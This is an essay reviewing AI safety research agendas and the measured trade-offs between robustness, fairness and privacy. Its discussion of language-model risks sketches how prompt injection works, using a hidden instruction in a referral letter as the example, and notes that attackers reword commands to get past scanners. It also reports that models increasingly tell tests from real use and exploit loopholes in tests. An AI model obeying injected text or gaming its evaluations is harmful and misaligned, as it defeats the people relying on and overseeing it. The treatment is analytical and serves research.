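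Systemic safety has only two pages in chapter 3, but several later chapters expand on it. In 2021 it mostly meant using ML to defend computers and advise governments, whereas in the textbook Hendrycks is more concerned with how organisations and states behave. Chapter 4 covers the principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access it needs. A hospital following it would let the agent that plans discharges read the bed records but not change the settings of the system that monitors it. Chapter 7 uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain how competitors can all take risks that each would prefer to avoid. These chapters partly answer Raji and Dobbe's complaint that the 2016 agenda overlooked the organisations that operate AI.

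In the introduction, Hendrycks leaves many present harms, including misinformation, privacy breaches and environmental damage, for other writers to cover. The 2016 and 2021 agendas also left out privacy. Fairness now has its own section.

### What the textbook teaches about fairness

The main example is COMPAS, software that US courts have used to predict which defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its makers replied that the scores were calibrated. Both claims can be true. Suppose that, in both groups, 60% of the people a court's software rates "high" reoffend and 20% of those it rates "low" do.

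| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high | 50 (30 reoffend) | 25 (15 reoffend) |
| Rated low | 50 (10 reoffend) | 75 (15 reoffend) |
| Wrongly rated high, among those who don't reoffend | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Wrongly rated low, among those who do | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The ratings mean the same thing in each group, but people who will not reoffend are more likely to be rated high-risk if they are in group A. The software also fails demographic parity, since it rates 50% of group A and 25% of group B as high-risk. Hendrycks reports a theorem that no classifier can satisfy calibration, equalised odds and demographic parity together unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

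He also explains why deleting a sensitive feature may not help. When developers removed gender from a system that matched donated organs to patients, women remained at a disadvantage because body size and creatinine (a substance in the blood) still indicated gender. He recommends independent audits, gradual release and consulting the people a system will affect, and says that technical corrections alone are not enough. This is a sound introduction and covers more than the earlier agendas did.

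A fairness researcher would still want a closer examination of the data. Hendrycks writes that reoffending is more common among disadvantaged minorities, but studies usually measure it by new arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol. A fairness test on arrest records can therefore miss unfair treatment, as a test on the hospital's cost records could. The textbook mentions errors in labelling but doesn't apply the point to COMPAS. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023), a whole book on the subject, critically examines datasets and the harms associated with them. It also discusses when it is legitimate to automate a decision at all, which can't be settled by comparing error rates.

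### Wellbeing and social welfare

The second half of chapter 6 is about what a beneficial AI system should aim for. Hendrycks presents three theories of wellbeing and applies each to a chatbot. If wellbeing is pleasure, the chatbot might entertain its users. If it is getting what one wants, the chatbot might treat continued use as a sign of success, though addicted users also keep coming back. If it consists of goods such as knowledge and friendship, the chatbot might encourage users to finish projects and learn.

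Students also learn to measure wellbeing. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year in perfect health, and a year with a missing limb might count as 0.7. Hendrycks notes that such weights are subjective and cover only health. Disability advocates also object that if a hospital can save only one of two people, each with ten years to live, a system that maximises QALYs would select the one with all their limbs, because that yields 10 QALYs rather than 7.

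A social welfare function combines everyone's wellbeing into one number. In the textbook's example, a planning committee chooses among three projects for a community of three people. The last row below is an additional calculation.

| | Health clinic | Education programme | Green park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Ben | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Cara | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Sum | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Lowest score | 4 | 5 | 3 |
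| Product | 192 | 240 | 210 |

A utilitarian adds up the scores and builds the park. The maximin rule, which Hendrycks takes from the philosopher John Rawls, ranks projects by how well the worst-off person does and selects the education programme. (Hendrycks later says that it selects the clinic, but the scores he gives there don't match his own table.) Voting doesn't help, because each person's first choice is different. A compromise is the logarithmic function

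W = log w₁ + log w₂ + log w₃,

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the three people's scores. It ranks projects in the same order as the product of the scores, so it also selects the education programme. Under this rule, raising a person from 2 to 4 is worth as much as raising someone else from 4 to 8.

None of these rules can detect discrimination between groups. Suppose one policy gives two patients from group A a wellbeing of 8 and two from group B a wellbeing of 4, while another gives each group one patient at 8 and one at 4. The sum is 24, the lowest score is 4 and the product is 1,024 under both policies, so all three rules rate them as equal. Fairness measures, in contrast, can miss harm that falls on everyone. A hospital that turns everyone away satisfies demographic parity, but the harm would lower its score under any of the welfare functions.

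The two approaches can be combined. Group-robust training is in effect the maximin rule applied to groups. Hendrycks also cites Rawls in the section on fairness, so the textbook contains the parts of this argument, about 50 pages apart.

The Center for AI Safety announced a free course based on its book *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* for July to October 2024, with nine weeks of discussion and a four-week project. A shorter version on Coursera, a commercial platform for online courses, has three modules. According to Hendrycks's website for the book, they cover what AI can do, its major risks and how to govern it. The description omits wellbeing and fairness, which suggests that the Center regards them as less essential than the rest.

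### Courses that start from ethics

Many university courses start from the technical material students are already learning and raise ethical questions about it, whereas the Center's course starts from possible disasters and looks for ML methods that would make them less likely. In 2019 Barbara Grosz and colleagues described Embedded EthiCS, a Harvard programme in which philosophers teach short modules inside ordinary computer science courses. A class on classifiers might discuss discrimination, and one on databases might discuss privacy. These modules also reach students who would never choose a course on ethics or safety, but students have to apply for the Center's course.

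*Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris, 2026) examined six ethics courses in depth, using materials such as syllabi and assignments. All six covered harms such as bias, privacy risks, surveillance and lost jobs. "Computational Ethics for NLP" linked the way programs process language to misinformation and profiling, and "Fairness in Machine Learning" also went into technical detail. But courses with more technical depth tended to cover less about how organisations use AI, while those with more social criticism often left out how the technology produced the harm. The courses combined technical and social material best in projects that required students to deal with both.

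The sample is small, and the researchers call the study work in progress. Three of the courses came from a single degree programme. The researchers excluded purely technical courses and ethics courses that did not deal with AI systems, so the gap they found appears even among courses likely to combine technical and ethical content. They do not list catastrophic risk among the harms.

Student groups have built courses around that missing subject. MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, has an eight-week curriculum for summer 2026. The topics in its *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) include deception, power-seeking and bioterrorism. A student could study both halves of the field by taking this reading group and a course on fairness, but would have to work out the connections alone.

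### Workshops, prizes and public money

In December 2022 Hendrycks and others held an ML Safety workshop on the four headings at NeurIPS, a leading ML conference. It offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for papers that explained how their work related to existential risk, the concern that motivated the agenda.

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the same conference with $50,000 in prizes, put the proposed contest over backdoors into practice. The organisers held another round in 2023, using language models. In 2025 the Center awarded $250,000 to eight safety benchmarks in a competition called SafeBench. Its categories were robustness, monitoring, alignment and "safety applications", which replaced systemic safety. One winner was AgentDojo, a test from ETH Zurich of whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. Researchers outside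 the Center were therefore doing work that fitted its headings, whether or not the headings had prompted it.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, offers stronger evidence. In February 2023 it invited proposals for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a programme it ran with two philanthropic foundations, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The synopsis begins almost exactly as the introduction to the Center's course does, with AI systems growing in size, gaining new abilities and entering high-stakes settings. NSF then calls for robustness to extreme events and monitoring for unsafe behaviour, which are two of the four headings.

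On 31 October 2023, NSF announced $10.9 million in awards. ExecutiveGov reported that eleven projects shared the money. They included work on reinforcement learning guided by formal specifications, which is closer to the verification research in the 2015 priorities than to honesty or machine ethics.

Some of the money came from a funder close to the agenda. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme as part of its work on risks from advanced AI, but the programme carried NSF's name and university researchers competed for the awards. The second deadline for proposals was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the programme.

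## Research agendas written for language models, 2023 to 2026

ChatGPT had been public for eleven months when NSF announced its safety awards in October 2023. Many safety researchers had already turned to large language models (LLMs), which are trained on vast amounts of text and will attempt almost any task a user describes. Most examples in the earlier agendas were systems with one job, such as a cleaning robot or an image classifier.

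A language model can pose a wider range of risks than a model built for one task. A model that predicts deaths from pneumonia can misjudge asthmatics, but it can't explain how to grow a virus. If a hospital uses a language model to read referral letters and answer patients' questions, the model may give worse advice to patients who write in Bengali, reveal one patient's history to another, or obey an instruction hidden in a letter. Outside the hospital, the same underlying model may help someone make a biological weapon. The company that trained the model may change all of these behaviours at once by changing the training.

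Agendas for language models tend to start from one type of system and list what can go wrong with it. Bias and privacy are hard to leave off such a list, though they may get very little space.

### Eighteen challenges

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, described 18 problems that make it difficult to establish that an LLM is safe. The 42 authors include an economist, a law scholar and David Krueger, who had co-written ARCHES. They thought language models raised problems that the agendas of 2016, 2020 and 2021 had not discussed. Like Amodei and colleagues, they prioritized problems that were not speculative. They wrote mainly for ML researchers new to the subject and posed more than 200 research questions, each about the size of a graduate thesis.

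| Group | Number of challenges | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific understanding of LLMs | 7 | How abilities change with size; how models reason; what happens when several agents interact |
| Development and deployment methods | 6 | Unreliable tests; attacks through the prompt; backdoors |
| Sociotechnical challenges | 5 | Choice of values; misuse; untrustworthy systems; economic disruption; weak governance |

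The first group of challenges is more about gaps in knowledge than about harm. Anwar and colleagues wanted assurance, meaning any evidence that a model is safe or aligned, and understanding how a model works is one kind of evidence. They call a model aligned if it is trying to do what its developer intends, and safe if it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harm. An aligned model can still be unsafe because it may be unable to do what it is trying to do. Alignment can even make a model more dangerous if its developer has bad intentions. Their definition of safety excludes deliberate harm, but their 18 challenges include malicious use.

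One challenge in the second group concerns attacks through the prompt. A jailbreak is a request worded so that a model does something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model reads while doing something else. Both exploit the way a language model receives its input, with the hospital's rules, the doctor's question and the text of a referral letter all in one sequence of tokens. The model may have learned to give the hospital's rules more weight, but nothing guarantees that it will. Anwar and colleagues describe this as a lack of robust privilege levels. The model may therefore treat the sentence "put this patient first" in a referral letter as a command.

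The hospital could scan letters for suspicious commands, or have another program paraphrase them first, but an attacker can reword the command until it gets through. The harm depends on what the attacker writes. One sentence could move a patient up the queue, another could make the assistant send out medical records, and a third could get it to answer a question about pathogens. A defence against one of these attacks might stop the others, which is a good technical reason to study the three harms together. Such a defence was still missing two years later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a competition in which people found over 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems, although developers had made attacks take much more effort.

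A challenge in the first group is that testing agents one at a time does not show how they will behave together. Agents might collude, or a group might be able to do things that none of its members can do alone. They might also fail together because they share the same underlying model. Suppose 100 hospitals each use an assistant that has a 1% chance of a serious failure this year. On average, one hospital will have a failure. If the assistants are unrelated and fail independently, the chance that all 100 fail is

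0.01^100 = 10^−200.

If they all run on one model with one hidden fault, it could be as high as 1%. A test of one hospital's assistant would give the same result in both cases, so it can't distinguish an occasional accident from a national emergency. Critch and Krueger had raised the general problem in ARCHES.

One of the sociotechnical challenges, "LLM-systems can be untrustworthy", covers bias, privacy, uneven performance and users' excessive reliance on models. This challenge takes up about three of the roughly 100 main pages, while governance gets about a dozen. A separate challenge on values covers how to justify a choice of values, how to handle conflicts between them, and how to find out which values a model already has. Fairness is therefore split up, with a model's biased answers under trustworthiness, disagreement about what is fair under values, and the effect of LLMs on inequality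 under economics. Fairness still gets more coverage than in the 2021 agenda.

### The Singapore meeting of 2025

On 26 April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss what safety researchers should work on. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and officials from government AI institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who had written the 2015 research priorities with Daniel Dewey, sat on the eight-person planning committee. The committee drafted a document from existing agendas and evidence reviews, then revised it several times after comments from participants.

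The result was Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which divides research into three areas.

| Area | What researchers would work on | What it could mean for the hospital's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Measuring how likely and how severe a harm is | Outside auditors test whether it leaks records |
| Development | Specifying, building and verifying a system | Its developer trains it to ignore commands in letters |
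| Control | Monitoring a system in use and intervening | A second program watches its messages and can stop them |

The development area keeps the 2015 distinction between building the system right and building the right system. The boundary between development and control depends on what counts as the system. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons belongs to development if it counts as part of the system, and to control if the system is only the model.

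The participants worked for competing companies and countries, so Song and colleagues pointed out "areas of mutual interest", research that competitors could share with little disadvantage to themselves. They compared this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but exchange safety information because a crash hurts the whole industry. One such area is setting agreed thresholds for unacceptable risk. Sharing methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model is harder to justify, since it might also help attackers.

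A document limited to what such a group can agree on may omit the most disputed subjects, much as the ETHICS dataset omitted the hardest moral questions. Song and colleagues still include loss of control of AI systems. They acknowledge that experts disagree widely about how likely it is, and treat the disagreement as a reason for more research.

The agenda left out research on AI policy, though it described technical work as necessary but not sufficient for safety. It concentrated on general-purpose AI. The pneumonia model, the health-cost algorithm and COMPAS were each built for a single task, so much of the best-known evidence about unfair algorithms concerns systems outside the agenda's main focus.

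The table of contents has headings for dangerous capabilities and loss of control, but it doesn't mention fairness or privacy. Song and colleagues suggest using field tests to study nine effects of AI, including those on privacy, inequality, misinformation and mental health. They give more attention to conflicting values, which they discuss under specification. They call disagreement about how AI should behave fundamentally unsolvable, but think that voting and the theory of group decisions could help people manage it.

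### What 53 experts considered promising

The Singapore document doesn't rank its topics, so it is little help to a funder choosing between them. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to produce a ranking in *Expert Survey*. They compiled 105 technical topics, drawing mainly on the challenges listed by Anwar and colleagues, and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew about. Fifty-three did so between December 2024 and March 2025.

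The respondents marked their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5. For importance, the statement was that solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. For tractability, it was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues then calculated

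promise = average importance × average tractability,

which can be at most 25. The table shows the three highest and three lowest of the 76 topics they ranked, with three from between.

| Rank | Topic | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting the abilities of larger models | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
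| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 10 | Managing conflicts between values | 4.50 | 4.00 | 18.00 |
| 51 | Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 |
| 65 | Resisting small adversarial changes to inputs | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 |
| 74 | Why very large networks can generalise well | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 75 | Implicit bias of optimisation algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
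| 76 | The geometry of the training loss | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

(The "implicit bias" in 75th place is a mathematical term for the kinds of solution that a training method favours. It has nothing to do with prejudice.)

The respondents preferred practical tests to theory. Six of the ten highest-ranked topics concern better evaluation of dangerous capabilities, and the bottom three concern the mathematics of training. The two-year limit may also have lowered the ranking of theory. One rating could change the order, because many topics had only three or four. If one of the three people who gave the top topic a 5 for importance had given it a 3, its average importance would have fallen to 4.33, its promise score to 18.42 and its rank to sixth. Of the 53 respondents, 52 considered at least one topic both important and tractable, but they were mostly judging subjects they worked on.

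Critch and Hendrycks ranked interpretability very differently, and the survey also suggests that their dispute may be about particular methods. Respondents largely agreed that checking whether interpretability methods work, which came 13th, was promising. They disagreed sharply about identifying the parts of a network that perform particular functions, which came 60th.

O'Brien and colleagues excluded topics with fewer than three ratings for either importance or tractability. This removed 29 topics, including all 20 under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. Hardly anyone rated these topics, so their exclusion is not evidence of how important experts considered them. The team had invited leading researchers on every topic, and later approached 45 more for the categories with few responses.

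The wording may have discouraged fairness researchers. A hiring program that rejects thousands of qualified women kills nobody and might cost much less than $10 billion, so it would not count as severe harm. The respondents' backgrounds may matter too, since 84% of those who stated their field worked in ML or computer science. But many fairness researchers also work in those fields, so this can't be the whole explanation. Conflicts between values ranked tenth, based on four ratings, so the survey did reach a few people interested in ethical questions.

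### The international reports drop bias and privacy

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned an international review of the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and on ways to manage those risks. Yoshua Bengio chairs the resulting series of reports, which are written for policymakers. They don't list problems for researchers to solve, but much of the structure of the Singapore agendas comes from them.

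The series covered bias from the start. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) named biased outputs, deepfakes and scams as harms that AI was already causing. The summary of the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), lists methods for reducing bias among the technical ways to address the risks, all of which had limitations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues published the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February 2026.

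| Subject | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Own section, under malfunctions | No section |
| Privacy | Own section, under systemic risks | No section |
| Reliability | Own section, under malfunctions | Own section, about 5 pages |
| Loss of control | Own section, under malfunctions | Own section, about 8 pages |

The 2025 edition found broad agreement that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. Experts disagreed about the next several years, with views ranging from loss of control being implausible to it being likely. A year later Bengio and colleagues reported that safety tests had become less reliable, because models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. They also described performance as uneven, with leading systems solving Mathematical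 Olympiad problems at gold-medal level but still sometimes miscounting the objects in a picture.

Bengio wrote in his foreword that "we have narrowed the scope to focus on 'emerging risks'", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. He argued that "the rigorous analysis the Report provides can be especially valuable" in such an uncertain area. He also wanted to complement other work, including that of a United Nations scientific panel on AI. According to a footnote, the new edition has a narrower scope than the 2025 edition, which covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright.

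The argument from uncertainty is reasonable. Researchers can measure discrimination in the records of hospitals and courts, whereas policymakers facing a new danger may have to act before there is much evidence. But the focus on the frontier doesn't fully explain the choice of subjects. The 2026 edition still has a section on AI-generated content in scams, blackmail and intimate images, and criminals don't need the most capable model to make a fake nude photograph. Newer models can also create new problems of bias, such as when a company lets an agent choose which job applicants to interview. The omission is better understood as a division of labour, and how well it works depends on whether the UN panel and others cover what Bengio and colleagues left out.

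### The 2026 agenda

Singapore held a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, and the updated agenda came out in July with contributors from 13 countries. The contributors followed much the same procedure and again did not rank the topics, but they marked those that the past year's events had made more urgent. They also added a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, with ten principles such as least privilege and human oversight.

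The main structural change in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is a fourth area, societal resilience, which had been a subsection of control in 2025. It covers preparing for failures that are not prevented, with measures such as repairing vulnerable software faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA and reporting incidents. This overlaps with systemic safety as described in 2021. The contributors gave it more prominence because incidents of misuse and malfunction had increased.

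Prevention is particularly difficult with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The survey's contributors estimated that these models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Users can switch off an open model's filters or retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Developers can try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but the best methods withstood only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. Removing the knowledge from the training data works better. In an experiment by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, a model trained without texts on biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as models protected after training.

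The contributors recommend that companies share such filters for both instructions on making biological weapons and images of child sexual abuse. The same technical remedy therefore applies to a catastrophic risk and a present harm to individuals. It would be much harder to apply to discrimination, because biased assumptions are spread through ordinary writing about doctors, nurses and criminals, whereas a developer can delete most documents about a particular virus.

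The agenda also recommends limiting what a system can do. According to the agenda, systems are hardest to control when they combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence, so it suggests removing one of the three where a task allows it. The hospital could stop its assistant from sending messages without approval, remove its knowledge of subjects it doesn't need, or use a less capable model for summarising notes. Although the agenda excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars, it treats making general systems narrower as a safety method. A hospital that followed this advice far enough would have something like the single-purpose models that fairness researchers have studied for years.

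The agenda applies its priorities to seven policy areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- child safety and image-based abuse
- mental health and consumer protection
- AI agents in the economy
- open-weight models
- loss of control

Several of these concern people whom AI has already harmed. The agenda cites a UNICEF estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned pictures of them into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. Language models had also played a part in suicides, sometimes by supporting vulnerable users' harmful beliefs and plans. The agenda has no separate policy area for discrimination or for privacy.

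A short passage on conflicting values takes up an argument from AI ethics. It warns against "pluralism washing", in which a company adapts a model to different groups' opinions and so draws attention away from systematic bias and the question of who holds power over AI. The warning supports the view that training methods cannot solve some problems of fairness, but the agenda leaves policy research to others.

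The contributors also concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. If so, some of the harm came from companies not using what researchers had already developed. Raji and Dobbe made a similar objection to the 2016 agenda. The contributors call for research into why organisations fail to apply safeguards, and for stronger incentives to apply them. They consider the science of child safety comparatively mature, and say the main obstacles are a lack of common standards, slow adoption, and safeguards that users can easily remove.

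## Measured conflicts and correlations between the components

The case for treating robustness, fairness and privacy as one field depends partly on how they affect one another, and would be weakest if they had no effect on one another. If a method improves two of them, researchers in both areas have a reason to share it. If it improves one but worsens another, they also have a reason to work together, because a team that measures only robustness won't notice that its method has made a product less fair.

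### One objective for robustness and fairness

Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), a form of group-robust training, divides the examples into groups and minimises the loss of whichever group does worst:

min_θ max_g L_g(θ).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g(θ) for its average loss on group g.

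A robustness researcher reaches this formula by preparing for an unknown mix of users. The speech recogniser has error rates of 2% for one accent and 20% for another. If a share q of its future users have the second accent, its overall error rate will be (1 − q) × 2% + q × 20%. This is highest, at 20%, when everyone has the second accent, so preparing for the worst mix means improving performance for the worst-served group. A fairness researcher reaches the same formula directly, by wanting to help the people whom the product serves worst.

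Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested group DRO on robustness and fairness problems in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They made the Waterbirds dataset by putting photographs of birds on new backgrounds, so that only 56 of 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A model that recognises water instead of birds gets those images wrong, which is a robustness failure. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the model had to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images showed blond men. The groups in this task depend on sex, as they often do in fairness research. In MultiNLI, the model had to decide how two sentences are related. Contradictions in that dataset often contain words such as "never", so a model can learn to rely on those words.

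The table gives test accuracy in per cent, first the average and then the worst group.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Fixed extra weight for small groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

Group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Fixed group weights did nearly as well on the image tasks, but on MultiNLI they overemphasised the rarest group and did worse than ordinary training. Group DRO updates the weights during training. In outline, it multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With η = 1, two groups with equal weights and losses of 0.1 and 1.1 would have weights of 27% and 73% after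 one update.

Group DRO was not enough by itself, because a large network can fit every training example, leaving almost no training loss to reduce even on the worst group. On CelebA, group DRO with standard settings scored 41.1% on the worst group, the same as ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues had to stop training early or penalise large parameters, so that the network could no longer memorise all the training examples and had to get some of them wrong.

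Group DRO also needs someone to define the groups and label each training example by group. Hashimoto had earlier applied the broader technique without group labels in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018). Group DRO would not prepare a hospital for an epidemic unlike anything in its records. If one group's labels contain many more errors than the others', the model may fit those errors, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). Group DRO does not correct a biased target either, such as health costs used in place of health needs.

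### Calibration against equal error rates

The 2021 agenda placed calibration under monitoring, while fairness researchers often ask for equal error rates. According to Hendrycks's textbook, a model usually can't have both. Chouldechova (2017) published a closely related result, which can be proved by counting alone, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* during the dispute over COMPAS.

Suppose a model flags some patients as likely to fall ill. The base rate p is the share of a group who will fall ill. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of those people the model fails to flag, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who stay healthy but are flagged. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who do fall ill. If a model gives only two ratings, calibration across groups requires the PPV to be the same in every group.

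In a group of N people, the model correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR). For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the N × (1 − p) people who stay healthy gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ. The next table shows two groups of 1,000 patients, each with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2.

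| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Will fall ill | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Stay healthy | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The hospital could reduce group A's false positive rate to 5% without changing the PPV, but the model would then miss 400 of the 500 people in that group who fall ill. It could instead raise group B's false positive rate to 20% by wrongly flagging 160 people, but then a flagged person would have an 80% chance of illness in group A and a 50% chance in group B.

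In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were equal for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. ProPublica found that it was nearly twice as high.

If a model gives scores, another option is to use a different threshold for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a case with base rates of 50% and 30%. With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the false positive rates were 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.3 raised its false positive rate to 26.9%, and the false negative rates also became nearly equal. But the model now flags a person with a 40% risk in the second group and not in the first. This helps people in the second group if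 a flag brings extra care, and harms them if it keeps them in jail.

Equal false positive rates may also be the wrong goal. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that they are a poor guide to a group's welfare. If 500 more healthy people joined group A and the model flagged none of them, the group's rate would fall from 20% to 10%, but nobody already in the group would be better off. A hospital can't decide from the mathematics alone which measure to give up, but the mathematics does show that a team responsible only for calibration would make that choice without knowing it.

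### What privacy costs small groups

Privacy can conflict with fairness because of how private training works. Each training record contributes to the update of the model's parameters. DP-SGD, the usual private method, scales down any contribution above a fixed size and adds random noise to the total, which limits what anyone can learn about a single record.

Suppose 90 typical patients each pull the model with a strength of 1, and 10 unusual patients, for whom the model is badly wrong, each pull it in another direction with a strength of 5. The totals are 90 and 50. If each patient's pull is limited to 1, the totals become 90 and 10, and the same amount of noise hides the unusual patients' total more easily.

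Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found such an effect in models for both images and text. A privately trained model that classified faces by gender was much less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and the gap was larger than without private training. To compare groups, Esipova and colleagues use the accuracy that each group k loses, a definition that *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) adopts:

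π_k = acc(θ*; D_k) − E[acc(θ̃; D_k)],

where θ* is the ordinary model, θ̃ is the private one and D_k is the group's data. In an extreme case from *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), well-represented classes lost 7 percentage points and an underrepresented class lost 68, a gap of 61 points.

In tests on Adult, a census dataset with fewer women than men, women's loss was not consistently larger than men's. Besides group size, the loss depends on the type of model, the privacy method and how complicated each group's data are.

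The people who get worse predictions may also get less privacy. DP-SGD guarantees everyone a minimum level of privacy, but a record with less influence on training reveals less, so researchers can calculate a separate ε for each person. A higher ε means weaker protection. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) reports that, in a dataset of faces, the racial group with the lowest accuracy had an average ε 35.1% higher than the group with the highest accuracy. Simulated attacks to identify whose records were in the training data showed a similar difference in actual risk. In a hospital, this could mean that the patients who get the least accurate predictions are also the easiest to identify.

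PATE, a private training method, harms small groups less than DP-SGD does at similar levels of privacy, according to *SoK* (2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy. In PATE, several "teacher" models learn from separate parts of the data and vote, with added noise, on the labels used to train a final model. Other remedies have reduced the gap between groups in experiments but do not guarantee fairness.

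### Robustness that helps some classes more than others

Adversarial training makes an image classifier more robust by training it on altered images. For each image, a program looks for the small change that most increases the model's loss.

Adversarial training helps some classes more than others. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) tested it on CIFAR10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. After the training, the model misclassified 6.1% of ordinary car images and 34.3% of attacked ones, the lowest error rates for any class. The training added many more errors on ordinary images for cats and dogs than for cars and ships, and prevented fewer errors under attack. The differences between classes had been small before the training. *GF-Score* (2026) reports that accuracy under attack can vary by over 30 points between classes.

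One reason is that some classes look alike, so an attacker has to change less to make a cat look like a dog than like a car. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found gaps between classes across many datasets and model types. Giving the harder classes more weight narrowed the gaps but lowered overall accuracy or robustness.

Later methods are more selective. *DAFA* (2024) concentrates on the boundaries between a hard class and the classes most similar to it, because moving these helps more than moving its boundaries with less similar classes. *GF-Score* also lists FAAL, a 2024 method that uses distributionally robust optimisation, so the idea behind group DRO can also reduce a conflict between robustness and fairness.

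The evidence for unfairness to people is indirect, because the gaps are between classes such as cats, not between groups of people. The same gaps would matter in a hospital if the classes were diseases and one of them mostly affected a particular group.

### Safetywashing

Comparing many models can also show which properties are correlated. Ren and colleagues, most of them from the Center for AI Safety, suspected that some safety benchmarks mainly measure general ability. They use the word "safetywashing" for presenting gains in ability as progress on safety.

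They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and medical questions, and rescaled each test to mean 0 and variance 1, which gave a matrix B with one row per model. They then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, called the first principal component (PC₁), and used it to give model i a capability score of (B · PC₁)_i. This score captured 70.8% of the variation between the chat models.

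Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with a higher score always meaning safer, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. For n models with no ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two rankings of five models differ only because two neighbours have changed places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, or 90%. Tests of general ability had a mean correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low.

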